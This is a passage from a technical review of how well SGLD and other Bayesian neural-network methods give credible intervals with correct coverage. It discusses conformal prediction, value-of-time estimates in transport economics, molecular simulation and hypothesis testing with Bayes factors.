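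*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) still described the experiment as the largest of its kind. That paper compares deep ensembles with ensembles of Bayesian neural networks, and finds that once the ensembles are large enough, the deep ensembles generally do as well or better on data like the training data.

### Small-batch microcanonical sampling in 2026

Recent work has mostly replaced the impractical reference with ones that are easier to compute. Sommer and colleagues developed a microcanonical sampler that uses batch noise in place of injected noise. They first tested it on three ten-dimensional distributions with known moments, adding gradient noise that was larger on average than the gradient. They scored each sampler by its squared error in the second moment, $E[\theta^2]$, relative to the variance of $\theta^2$.

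On a Gaussian target with noise that differed in size between directions, SGLD scored 0.184, the new sampler with preconditioning 0.038, and the full-batch version 0.0001. For a Gaussian centred on zero, these scores correspond to typical errors in the variance of about 61%, 28% and 1%. If SGLD overestimates the variance, as theory predicts for batch noise, a nominal 95% interval would contain nearly 99% of the posterior probability. The new sampler was usually better than SGLD, but not always by much. On a banana-shaped target with correlated noise, it scored 0.070 and SGLD scored 0.074.

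On three real regression datasets, Sommer and colleagues gave the small-batch samplers the same number of passes through the data as the full-batch sampler. The table shows the average log predictive density (higher is better) on held-out data.

| Sampler | Airfoil noise | Bike sharing | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch microcanonical | 0.665 | 0.226 | 2.204 |
| Small-batch microcanonical, preconditioned | 0.633 | 0.221 | 2.018 |
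| Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.177 | 0.145 | 1.063 |

The new sampler performs almost as well as the full-batch version. That comparison leaves out plain SGLD, but the image tests include its cyclical version. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11.2 million parameters, cyclical SGLD and the new sampler both had an accuracy of 91.4%, with log predictive densities of −0.258 and −0.260. A deep ensemble had an accuracy of 90.0% and a log predictive density of −0.303. With a larger network on a different image set, the new sampler did slightly better than cyclical SGLD on both measures.

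A well-run variant of SGLD is therefore still competitive for prediction in 2026. The evidence about its intervals has hardly advanced, because these main comparisons use likelihood and error scores and do not measure coverage. Yao and colleagues showed in 2019 that such scores can rank the worse posterior higher. The sampling methods' advantage over the deep ensemble also seems at odds with the 2025 finding about plain ensembles, although that finding concerns large ensembles, and sampling can improve small ones more.

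### Intervals for class probabilities

In classification, a network predicts the probability of each class, and a credible interval for that probability is an interval for the function. In *Comparing the quality of neural network uncertainty estimates for classification problems*, Ries, Baiyasi and colleagues (2023) first tested such intervals from several methods on a simulated aerial image containing small hidden targets. They counted the pixels that each method could classify with high confidence, meaning that its 80% interval for the probability of a target lay entirely below 0.2 or entirely above 0.8. The share was 81% for Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling, 71% for a deep ensemble and 27% for variational inference. The test image has more than 1.5 million pixels, so a ten-point gap is about 150,000 pixels, and the image gave no way to tell which method was right.

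They then built a two-class problem with known class probabilities, simulated 100 datasets from it, and fitted networks with two layers of 10 units. The ensemble, the bootstrap and dropout each used 100 sets of predictions. Calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence in its answers and the share that are correct.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width | Calibration error |
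|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 91% | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Bootstrap | 84% | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Dropout | 67% | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Variational inference | 59% | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Deep ensemble | 48% | 0.09 | 0.04 |

Encouragingly, with a small network and a good Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, Bayesian intervals for the function had their nominal coverage, at least on average over inputs. The comparison did not include SGLD. Variational inference had the widest intervals but covered only 59%, so its intervals must often have been in the wrong place.

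Deep ensembles came last here but first in the regressions of Staber and Da Veiga. The problems differ, and so do the targets of the intervals. The regressions measured coverage of noisy outcomes, which can hide that an ensemble's members agree too closely. Those members differ only in their random starts, so, as Ries and colleagues note, the spread between them reflects uncertainty about the optimisation but not the variation between samples of data. The bootstrap adds that variation with the same amount of computation, and its coverage was 84%.

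Four methods whose coverage runs from 48% to 91% have the same calibration error. Calibration error is computed from the average prediction, and a network can score well on it without any posterior draws. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (Knolle, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) used SGLD-style noise to protect the privacy of training data. On handwritten digits, its method had a calibration error of 0.0044, against 0.0210 for the standard private method and 0.0020 for ordinary training without privacy. The method keeps a single parameter setting, so it has no credible intervals. Low calibration error is therefore not evidence that SGLD's credible intervals have the right coverage.

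### Data that differ from the training data

Held-out observations normally come from the same source as the training data, which is the easiest case for coverage. Kompa and colleagues measured the coverage of 95% prediction intervals on nine regression datasets, and of 95% prediction sets on three image collections that they also tested in distorted form. A prediction set contains the most probable labels, added in order until their total probability reaches 95%. They tested ensembles, dropout and variational inference, but not SGLD.

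On the regression datasets, variational inference and Gaussian processes had average coverage above 95%, while ensembles and dropout fell well short. Part of the shortfall may come from how the intervals were built. For the ensemble, Kompa and colleagues took the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the predictions of 40 ordinary networks. As described, these intervals reflect only the disagreement between networks and leave out the noise in the outcomes, so they are intervals for the function and should not be expected to contain 95% of noisy outcomes.

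All methods had high coverage on undistorted images, but coverage fell as corruption, such as blur or added noise, became more severe. On CIFAR-10, ensembles and dropout still reached 95% coverage in at least half of the tests up to the third of five severity levels. The prediction sets grew with the distortion, so their size is useful as a warning signal. On rotated and shifted digits, the size of variational inference's sets closely tracked the severity of the shift. But on ImageNet, no method's sets grew enough to keep coverage at 95%.

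A better approximation to the posterior does not solve this. On the same corrupted version of CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), their reference for the posterior, was the least accurate method they tried. SGLD and deep ensembles were consistently more robust, and a single ordinary network outperformed HMC when the corruption was severe. Even the exact posterior depends on the assumed model, which does not account for corruptions such as blur.

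### Conformal prediction

If prediction intervals miss too often, conformal prediction can correct them without any change to the network. The usual version, split conformal prediction, takes a model that is already trained and a calibration set that played no part in training. With SGLD draws for a regression, the steps are:

1. Run the chain on the training data, and compute the predictive mean $\mu(x)$ and predictive standard deviation $s(x)$, including noise, from the draws.
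2. For each of the $n$ calibration observations, compute the score $r_i = |y_i - \mu(x_i)| / s(x_i)$.
3. Sort the scores and let $\tau$ be the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval.
4. Report $\mu(x) \pm \tau\, s(x)$ for every new input.

If the predictive distribution is Gaussian and correct, $\tau$ is near 1.96. If the reported standard deviations are half what they should be, $\tau$ is near 3.9 and the interval doubles in width.

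With 100 calibration observations, $\tau$ is the 96th smallest score. Add one new observation from the same source, and its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 positions in the combined order. It is therefore no larger than $\tau$ with probability 96/101, or just over 95%. The argument makes no use of the network, the prior or the sampler. It requires only that the calibration and new observations are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Scemama and Kapusta (2023), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Coverage of Combining Split Conformal Prediction*, give the general form,

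$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper bound also requires that the scores have a continuous distribution.

This probability is an average over calibration sets and inputs. Coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 percentage points for 100 calibration observations and 0.7 for 1,000. Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds another source of error. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) recommends reporting an exact binomial confidence interval for the measured coverage. If 48 of 50 test outcomes fall inside their prediction intervals, the confidence interval runs from 86% to 99.5%.

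The more serious limitation is that the guarantee averages over inputs. Two equally common groups of inputs with coverage of 100% and 90% satisfy a 95% guarantee. Dividing by $s(x)$ helps if the network can identify which inputs are noisy, and a good posterior is valuable here, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

Conformal prediction cannot give an interval for a parameter, a function value or an effect, because step 2 compares predictions with observed outcomes, and these quantities are not observed. In the earlier example, the conformal interval extends about 2.05 either side of the prediction for a network with errors of 0.3, and 1.96 for a perfect network. The first network's error widens the interval by 4%, but the interval doesn't show how much of its width comes from that error. For a choice model, conformal prediction gives a set of alternatives, such as "car or train",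 which doesn't show how much the traveller would pay to save an hour.

### Conformal prediction with Bayesian networks

Combining the two methods should give the guarantee of one and the input-dependent uncertainty of the other. Scemama and Kapusta tested the combination on CIFAR-10, using 1,000 images for calibration and scoring each label by one minus the probability the network gave it. The table compares ordinary 95% prediction sets with conformal ones on the calibration images.

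| Network | Coverage of ordinary sets | Labels per ordinary set | Labels per conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, ordinary training | 88% | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| Deep ensemble | 95% | 1.76 | 1.72 |
| Variational inference | 99% | 2.97 | 1.85 |
| Stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 99% | 2.82 | 1.80 |
| Laplace approximation | 99% | 4.96 | 2.06 |

Every alternative to the single network gives smaller conformal sets, so better uncertainty estimates make the corrected sets more informative. Coverage before the correction is 99% partly because a set has to include whole labels, which usually pushes its total probability above 95%.

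The coverage guarantee of conformal prediction no longer holds when the data shift, because the calibration images and the new ones are not exchangeable. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (2023) proposes testing this for regression by calibrating intervals to exact coverage on validation data, then measuring coverage again on shifted test data. For classification, Scemama and Kapusta found that the effect of conformal prediction depends on whether the network was already overconfident. It enlarged the prediction sets of the overconfident single network, which also helped on corrupted images, but shrank those of the underconfident Bayesian networks. With stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the sets lost about one label on average, and coverage on corrupted images dropped by as much as 20 percentage points.

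They found the same pattern in medical scans. They calibrated on 500 scans that showed organs from one angle and tested on scans from another. The correction lowered the coverage of stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo by about 21 points, while a different conformal score raised the single network's coverage by about 10 points.

SGLD intervals can be too wide or too narrow, and the drawback of a conformal correction depends on which. Narrowing intervals that are too wide would remove a margin that might have helped on unfamiliar inputs. If the intervals are too narrow, the correction would widen them all by the same factor, even if the missing uncertainty was concentrated at a few inputs.

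## Applied conclusions and hypothesis tests

When the true value is unknown, an applied researcher can only check whether an estimate is plausible and whether it stays similar when the prior, starting point or model changes. In transport economics, SGLD estimates from a fully connected network failed these checks. In molecular simulation, where a reference value exists, even the best intervals sometimes did not contain it.

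### The value of travel time

Villarraga and Daziano fitted their structured network and a fully connected one to 3,277 commutes in New York by public transport, by car, by bicycle or on foot. They also used a Swiss survey in which people chose between two train routes with different prices, durations, frequencies and numbers of changes. In both cases they wanted to estimate the value of travel time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. Earlier studies had put it at \$10 to \$35 for New York car trips, \$10 to \$14 for public transport there, and 17 francs on average for the Swiss trains.

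The penalty in the table, which acts as the prior, applies to the scales of the nonlinear parts in the structured network and to all the weights in the fully connected one.

| Network and penalty | New York: accuracy | New York: value of an hour | Swiss trains: accuracy | Swiss trains: value of an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured, penalty from cross-validation | 78.2% | Positive | 79.3% | Positive |
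| Structured, no penalty | 75.6% | Positive | 81.7% | Positive |
| Fully connected, penalty from cross-validation | 78.7% | Many negative, sizes up to \$1,000 | 53.3% | Many negative, sizes above 200 francs |
| Fully connected, no penalty | 76.2% | Many negative, sizes up to \$200 | 60.4% | Positive, up to 80 francs |

In the New York data, the two networks predict equally well, but the fully connected one implies that the median commuter would pay for a longer journey. An analyst could not have detected this problem from predictive accuracy, but could have detected a problem in the Swiss data by comparing accuracy with the 50% expected from random guessing.

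Positive values of time are a weak test because the structured network's chain starts from a linear model, which gives everyone the same value of time. The Swiss results also show that a positive sign is not enough. The two routes are labelled only 1 and 2, and their average prices and durations are almost identical, so the value of time should hardly depend on the label. The unpenalised fully connected network gave positive values for both routes, but the two distributions differed substantially in location and spread.

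The prior matters for the structured network too. In New York, changing the penalty changed the size of the estimates and also whether car or public transport had the higher median value of time, so a planner's conclusion about which travellers gain more from a faster journey would depend on the penalty. A credible interval computed under one penalty does not include this variation. Cross-validation does not settle the choice, because it selects the penalty by predictive accuracy. On the Swiss trains, the penalty it selected predicted new choices worse than no penalty.

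Villarraga and Daziano present these results as histograms, which are easy to misread. They average each traveller's value of time over the SGLD draws and plot the averages, so the histogram's width reflects how much travellers differ, not how uncertain any one value is. If every traveller's average lay between \$15 and \$25 while the draws for each traveller ran from −\$10 to \$50, the histogram would be narrow and entirely positive, even though the sign of each traveller's value of time would be uncertain. The case studies give no credible intervals and use the draws only to stabilize the point estimates.

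They may not steady them much, because a few draws with a cost effect near zero can dominate an average of ratios. This could account for part of the \$1,000 values. The median over the draws would be more stable.

### Molecular simulation

Chemists simulate molecules by computing the forces between atoms at each moment and moving the atoms accordingly. A neural network can learn these forces from calculations that take more computing time. Thaler, Doehner and Zavadlav (2022), in *Scalable Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Network Potentials*, sampled such networks with preconditioned SGLD. Unlike the transport economists, they could compare their results with detailed reference simulations.

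The simplest problem was to learn the energy of a pair of particles as a function of distance from 100 exact values, all within a narrow range of distances. A single SGLD chain fitted that range best, with an error of 0.011 against 0.023 for ten chains, but its intervals were far too narrow outside the range. Ten chains from different random starts and ten separately trained networks both gave intervals that contained the true curve over a broad range of distances. A single chain of the No-U-Turn Sampler, a full-batch form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, also stayed in one mode, so the failure was not specific to SGLD.

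The second problem was a model of liquid water with one particle per molecule. Thaler and colleagues trained it at 298 kelvin and then predicted the arrangement of molecules at 260 kelvin. At 260 kelvin, one chain was highly overconfident, but several chains gave accurate intervals. At the training temperature, even several chains were overconfident, mainly because their average prediction was biased. A deep ensemble gave slightly better intervals, although each member made only 100 passes through the data, compared with 10,000 for each chain.

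These chains ran at a posterior temperature of 0.01, because simulations with small training sets became unstable at a temperature of 1. In a Gaussian model with a correct likelihood, a temperature of 0.01 would make the spread ten times too small. The useful width of the multi-chain intervals therefore probably comes mostly from the different starting points. Thaler and colleagues suggest that the likelihood may undercount the information in each molecular configuration, in which case a temperature somewhat below 1 would be justified.

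In the third problem, a small molecule called alanine dipeptide, every method's interval missed parts of the reference distribution of the molecule's angles. More sampling would not have removed this error. Thaler and colleagues examined a network that did match the reference, trained on the same data with a different objective. Its posterior density was lower than that of a typical SGLD draw by a factor of $e^{25872}$, so even a perfect sampler would practically never have drawn it. Ten times as much data did not significantly reduce the error either. The error came from misspecification, because the objective measured the accuracy of forces, and accurate forces did not guarantee accurate angles.

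Thaler and colleagues removed simulations that had become stuck in physically impossible states, 7 of 40 from the multi-chain results and 13 of 40 from the ensemble's. With those simulations included, the intervals mostly covered the reference. A user who discards strange draws should therefore report how many, because those draws may account for much of the uncertainty.

### From an interval to a test

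An analyst who wants to test whether travellers would pay \$20 to save an hour can compute a 95% interval and reject the hypothesis if \$20 lies outside it. If $\theta_0$ is the hypothesised value and $C(D)$ the interval from dataset $D$, the rate of false rejections is

$$P_{D \sim p(\cdot \mid \theta_0)}\big(\theta_0 \notin C(D)\big) = 1 - \text{Cover}(\theta_0).$$

A 5% test requires 95% coverage when $\theta_0$ is the true value. In the smaller simulated choice datasets, the fully connected network's intervals covered the true ratios 80.8% of the time on average, so tests based on them would have rejected the true ratios about 19% of the time, nearly four times the nominal rate. The linear model's intervals for one ratio had 24% coverage with 10,000 observations, so tests based on them would have rejected that ratio's true value 76% of the time.

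Those rates apply to the particular true values in the simulation. Most tests in economics have a null hypothesis of zero effect, and coverage can be different when the true effect is zero. In the earlier example of one Gaussian measurement and a standard Gaussian prior, a test based on the credible interval falsely rejects a true mean of 0 about 1% of the time and a true mean of 4 about 89% of the time.

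Coverage also does not measure power, the probability of rejecting a false hypothesis. A procedure that ignores the data, returning the whole number line 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise, has exactly 95% coverage but only 5% power against every alternative. SGLD with too large a step also loses power, because its intervals are too wide. If the true effect is three standard errors from zero, a correct 95% interval excludes zero 85% of the time. In the Gaussian model with 10,000 observations and batches of 100, a learning rate of 0.01 makes the interval 1.23 times the correct width and reduces power to 72%. A learning rate of 0.1 makes it 2.5 times the correct width and reduces power to 3%.

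In his thesis *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, Delaunoy (2024) argues that intervals that are too narrow do more harm than intervals that are too wide. Narrow ones lead scientists to refute correct theories, while wide ones only fail to refute wrong ones. That priority is reasonable in physics, where another experiment can follow, but less convincing when someone has to act on the result. For example, a transport agency may cancel a useful rail line because the interval was too wide to detect its benefit.

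### Hypotheses that suit a network

Swapping hidden units along with their weights doesn't change a network's predictions, so "weight 17 is zero" can be true of one parameter setting and false of another that makes identical predictions. The hypothesis therefore has to concern the function the network computes, for instance its slope at a given input or its average slope over a population.

The hypothesis that an input has no effect is a statement about the function, but it is still difficult to test. In a network with output $b\,\psi(ax)$, where $\psi$ is a smooth activation function with $\psi(0) = 0$, the input has no effect if $a = 0$ or $b = 0$. When $b = 0$, the value of $a$ does not affect the output, so the data contain no information about it. The hypothesis therefore corresponds to two crossing lines in the space of weights instead of one well-determined point, and the usual large-sample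 theory fails when the hypothesis is true.

The average squared slope measures an input's effect without relying on individual weights, but it cannot be negative, so practically every posterior draw is above zero, and so is the 2.5% quantile. A test that rejects "no effect" when the interval excludes zero would therefore reject every time, whether or not the input matters. The average slope avoids this problem because it can take either sign, but it misses effects that cancel. For example, if the output is $x^2$ and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average slope is zero.

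To test whether a ratio $m_k/m_l$, such as the value of time, equals \$20, an analyst can test whether $m_k - 20\,m_l$ is zero, which avoids the unstable division. Fieller's method applies this test to every possible value of the ratio and forms an interval from those it does not reject. Suppose the effect of an hour has mean −1.2 and standard deviation 0.2, the effect of a dollar has mean −0.06 and standard deviation 0.03, and the two are independent. The quantiles of the ratio give an interval from about \$7 to \$120, whereas Fieller's method gives about \$9 to \$1,000. If the estimates of the two effects are Gaussian with these standard deviations, Fieller's test falsely rejects 5% of the time, however close the denominator is to zero. The quantile interval has no such guarantee, and here its upper end is far too low.

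The chance of a false rejection grows with the number of tests. In 20 independent tests of true hypotheses, the chance of at least one false rejection is 64% at the 5% level and 99% at a 19% error rate. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Testing a separate hypothesis for each of the 3,277 New York commuters would then require quantiles so extreme that only about one in 130,000 independent draws would fall beyond each. SGLD runs produce far fewer independent draws than that.

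A solution that takes less computation is to find, for each draw, the largest deviation from the posterior mean over all travellers, measured in posterior standard deviations. The 95% quantile of these maxima then replaces 1.96 in every interval. This method accounts for the correlation between travellers and needs no extreme quantiles, but it depends on the joint posterior of all the effects being right.

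### Bayes factors

A Bayesian can also compare two hypotheses directly. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the null hypothesis divided by their probability under the alternative, so a value of 10 means that the null predicted the data ten times better. It can favour the null, while an interval that contains zero only fails to reject it. The Savage–Dickey ratio gives the Bayes factor from posterior draws. As *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing* (2020) explains for psychologists, it is

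$$BF_{01} = \frac{p(\theta_0 \mid D, H_1)}{p(\theta_0 \mid H_1)},$$

the height of the posterior at the null value divided by the height of the prior there, both under the alternative $H_1$. The identity also requires the priors on the remaining parameters to agree: the prior under the null must equal the alternative's prior once $\theta$ is fixed at $\theta_0$.

The answer depends heavily on the prior because of the denominator. Suppose an estimate is two standard errors from zero and the prior under the alternative is a Gaussian centred on zero.

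| Standard deviation of the prior (in standard errors) | 95% credible interval | Bayes factor for the null |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 to 2.39 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.03 to 3.93 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.04 to 3.96 | 13.5 |

Widening the prior from 10 to 100 hardly moves the interval, which excludes zero in both cases, but with the wider prior the Bayes factor favours the null by more than 13 to 1. Villarraga and Daziano give the linear coefficients of their model a prior of infinite variance, which is harmless for an interval but makes the Bayes factor meaningless, because the prior density at zero is zero.

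The ratio also needs an accurate posterior at one point, often far out in the tail. Arena and Marsman (2026), in *Bayesian Inference for Discrete Markov Random Fields Through Coordinate Rescaling*, studied this in graphical models, using an approximation that makes the posterior too narrow. If the null value is two posterior standard deviations from the centre, halving the width of the posterior lowers the density there by a factor of 200 and exaggerates the evidence against the null by the same factor. If the null value is at the centre, the same error doubles the apparent evidence for it. When Arena and Marsman rescaled their sampler to the right covariance, it reproduced the Bayes factors of the full likelihood. The spread of SGLD draws can be too narrow or too wide, and a Bayes factor is more sensitive to this error than an interval is.

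Even an accurate sampler needs enough draws near the null value, as *Detecting episodes of star formation using Bayesian model selection* (2020) warns. Only about one draw in 30,000 lies more than four standard deviations below the mean, so any estimate of the density there from 1,000 draws is an extrapolation. Hypotheses about several parameters are harder to test. In *Savage-Dickey density ratio estimation with normalizing flows for Bayesian model comparison* (2025), the classical estimate began to lose accuracy with four parameters, while a flexible density model fitted to the draws remained accurate. Testing whether all of an input's weights are zero in a network with 512 first-layer units would require a density in 512 dimensions.

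Reducing the hypothesis to one number does not always help. If an effect is the product of two weights with Gaussian priors, its prior and posterior densities are both infinite at zero, and only the limit of their ratio is meaningful. Marin and Robert (2009), in *On resolving the Savage-Dickey paradox*, show that the Savage-Dickey formula relies on a specific choice of the densities at the null value. The choice must be specified because changing a density at a single point does not change any probability.

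A region of practical equivalence replaces the single null value with a range. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a range of effects too small to matter, for example a value of time within \$1 of zero. The analyst rejects the null if the 95% interval lies entirely outside the range and accepts it if the interval lies entirely inside. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. This also works for the average squared slope, because values below 0.01 have positive posterior probability, while exactly zero has none. The method requires a defensible range and an interval of the right width. An SGLD interval that is too narrow will too often lie entirely inside or entirely outside the range.

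### Tests with frequentist guarantees

*Significance Tests for Neural Networks* (Horel and Giesecke, 2019) derives a test for the average squared slope that does not require a posterior. Because the squared slope is at its minimum under the null, small errors in the fitted function have no first-order effect on it, so the second-order term determines its distribution. The paper works out this distribution for a network with one hidden layer whose width grows with the data. The proof does not extend to deeper networks.

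In 250 simulated datasets with eight inputs, one of them irrelevant, the test detected all seven relevant inputs every time. This is not a hard test of power, because there were 100,000 observations and very little noise. A standard test in a linear regression detected the one linear effect but found the six nonlinear ones only 5% to 10% of the time.

The false rejection rate at the 5% level was less satisfactory. It was 35% with one of Horel and Giesecke's methods of approximating the theoretical distribution and 0% with the other. A 5% test that never rejects a true null is too cautious and may miss weaker effects, although they describe the second result as perfect. They set the scale of the distribution by adding pure noise inputs to the data, and such inputs would also suit SGLD. An analyst could add several and count how often they come out as relevant in a test based on the draws.

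For averages over a population, economists have a more general method. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, start from an economic model, such as a logit for whether a customer applies for a loan, and let a network predict its coefficients $\theta(x)$ from the customer's characteristics $x$. The target is the average of some function $H$ of these coefficients, such as a marginal effect or a willingness to pay. Simply averaging the network's predictions carries over its errors, so they compute for each customer $i$

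$$\hat\psi_i = H(\hat\theta(x_i)) - H_\theta(\hat\theta(x_i))\,\hat\Lambda(x_i)^{-1}\,\ell_\theta(y_i, t_i, \hat\theta(x_i)).$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the gradient of the loss for the customer's choice $y_i$ at interest rate $t_i$, $\hat\Lambda(x_i)$ estimates the average curvature of the loss for customers of that type, and $H_\theta$ is the derivative of $H$. The second term uses the customer's actual choice to correct the network's prediction. Each customer's prediction comes from networks trained on other customers, a step called cross-fitting. The estimate is the mean of the $\hat\psi_i$, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt n$.

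The correction removes the first-order effect of errors in $\hat\theta$. The remaining bias is of the order of the squared error in $\hat\theta$, or the product of the errors in $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\Lambda$. With 10,000 observations, errors of 0.1 in both leave a bias of about 0.01, as large as a typical standard error of $1/\sqrt n$. The theorem therefore requires both errors to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, which the theory for networks guarantees only if the functions are smooth enough for the number of continuous inputs. The theorem also requires the economic model to be correct and the curvature matrix to be invertible for every type of customer.

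In data on 40,507 South African customers whom a lender had offered random interest rates, Farrell and colleagues estimated a marginal effect of the interest rate of −0.263, with a 95% interval from −0.354 to −0.173. A simple model without a network gave −0.251, inside the interval. But for the expected profit from personalised rates, the corrected estimate lay outside the uncorrected interval, so the network's errors had shifted the estimate by more than the interval's margin of error. In another example, the standard error without cross-fitting was about a third of the one with it, and they regard the smaller one as most likely invalid. They also caution that the approximation can be poor in finite samples because it ignores which first-step method produced $\hat\theta$.

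An SGLD user could take the posterior mean as $\hat\theta$ and compute the interval from the corrected scores, so that the interval no longer depends on the spread of the draws. No theorem shows that SGLD reaches the required accuracy, and the method gives no interval for an individual traveller.

*Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) presents FreB, a procedure that uses the posterior density at a candidate value $\theta_0$ as a test statistic rather than reading an interval directly from the posterior. The p-value is the share of datasets generated with $\theta_0$ as the true value for which this density is no higher than it is for the observed data. The confidence set contains every $\theta_0$ whose p-value exceeds 5%. An inaccurate posterior can make the set larger than necessary, but it does not invalidate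 the test.

In the Gaussian example, when the true mean is 4, the centre of the credible interval is within 2.82 of it in 95% of datasets. The credible interval extends only 1.39 on either side of its centre, so accepting 4 whenever the centre is within 2.82 restores 95% coverage. In an astronomical application, Carzon and colleagues found that 90% credible regions for the properties of stars had almost no chance of containing the true values over large parts of the parameter space, and that FreB restored the coverage to 90%.

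FreB learns these thresholds from examples with known parameters, and the examples must come from the same process as the real data. Astronomers have such examples, because they can simulate spectra and have precise measurements of some stars. Nobody has a sample of travellers with known values of time, so a choice modeller would have to invent the utility functions, simulate datasets from them and run an SGLD chain on each. The p-values would then be valid for real travellers only if the simulation reproduces how they choose.
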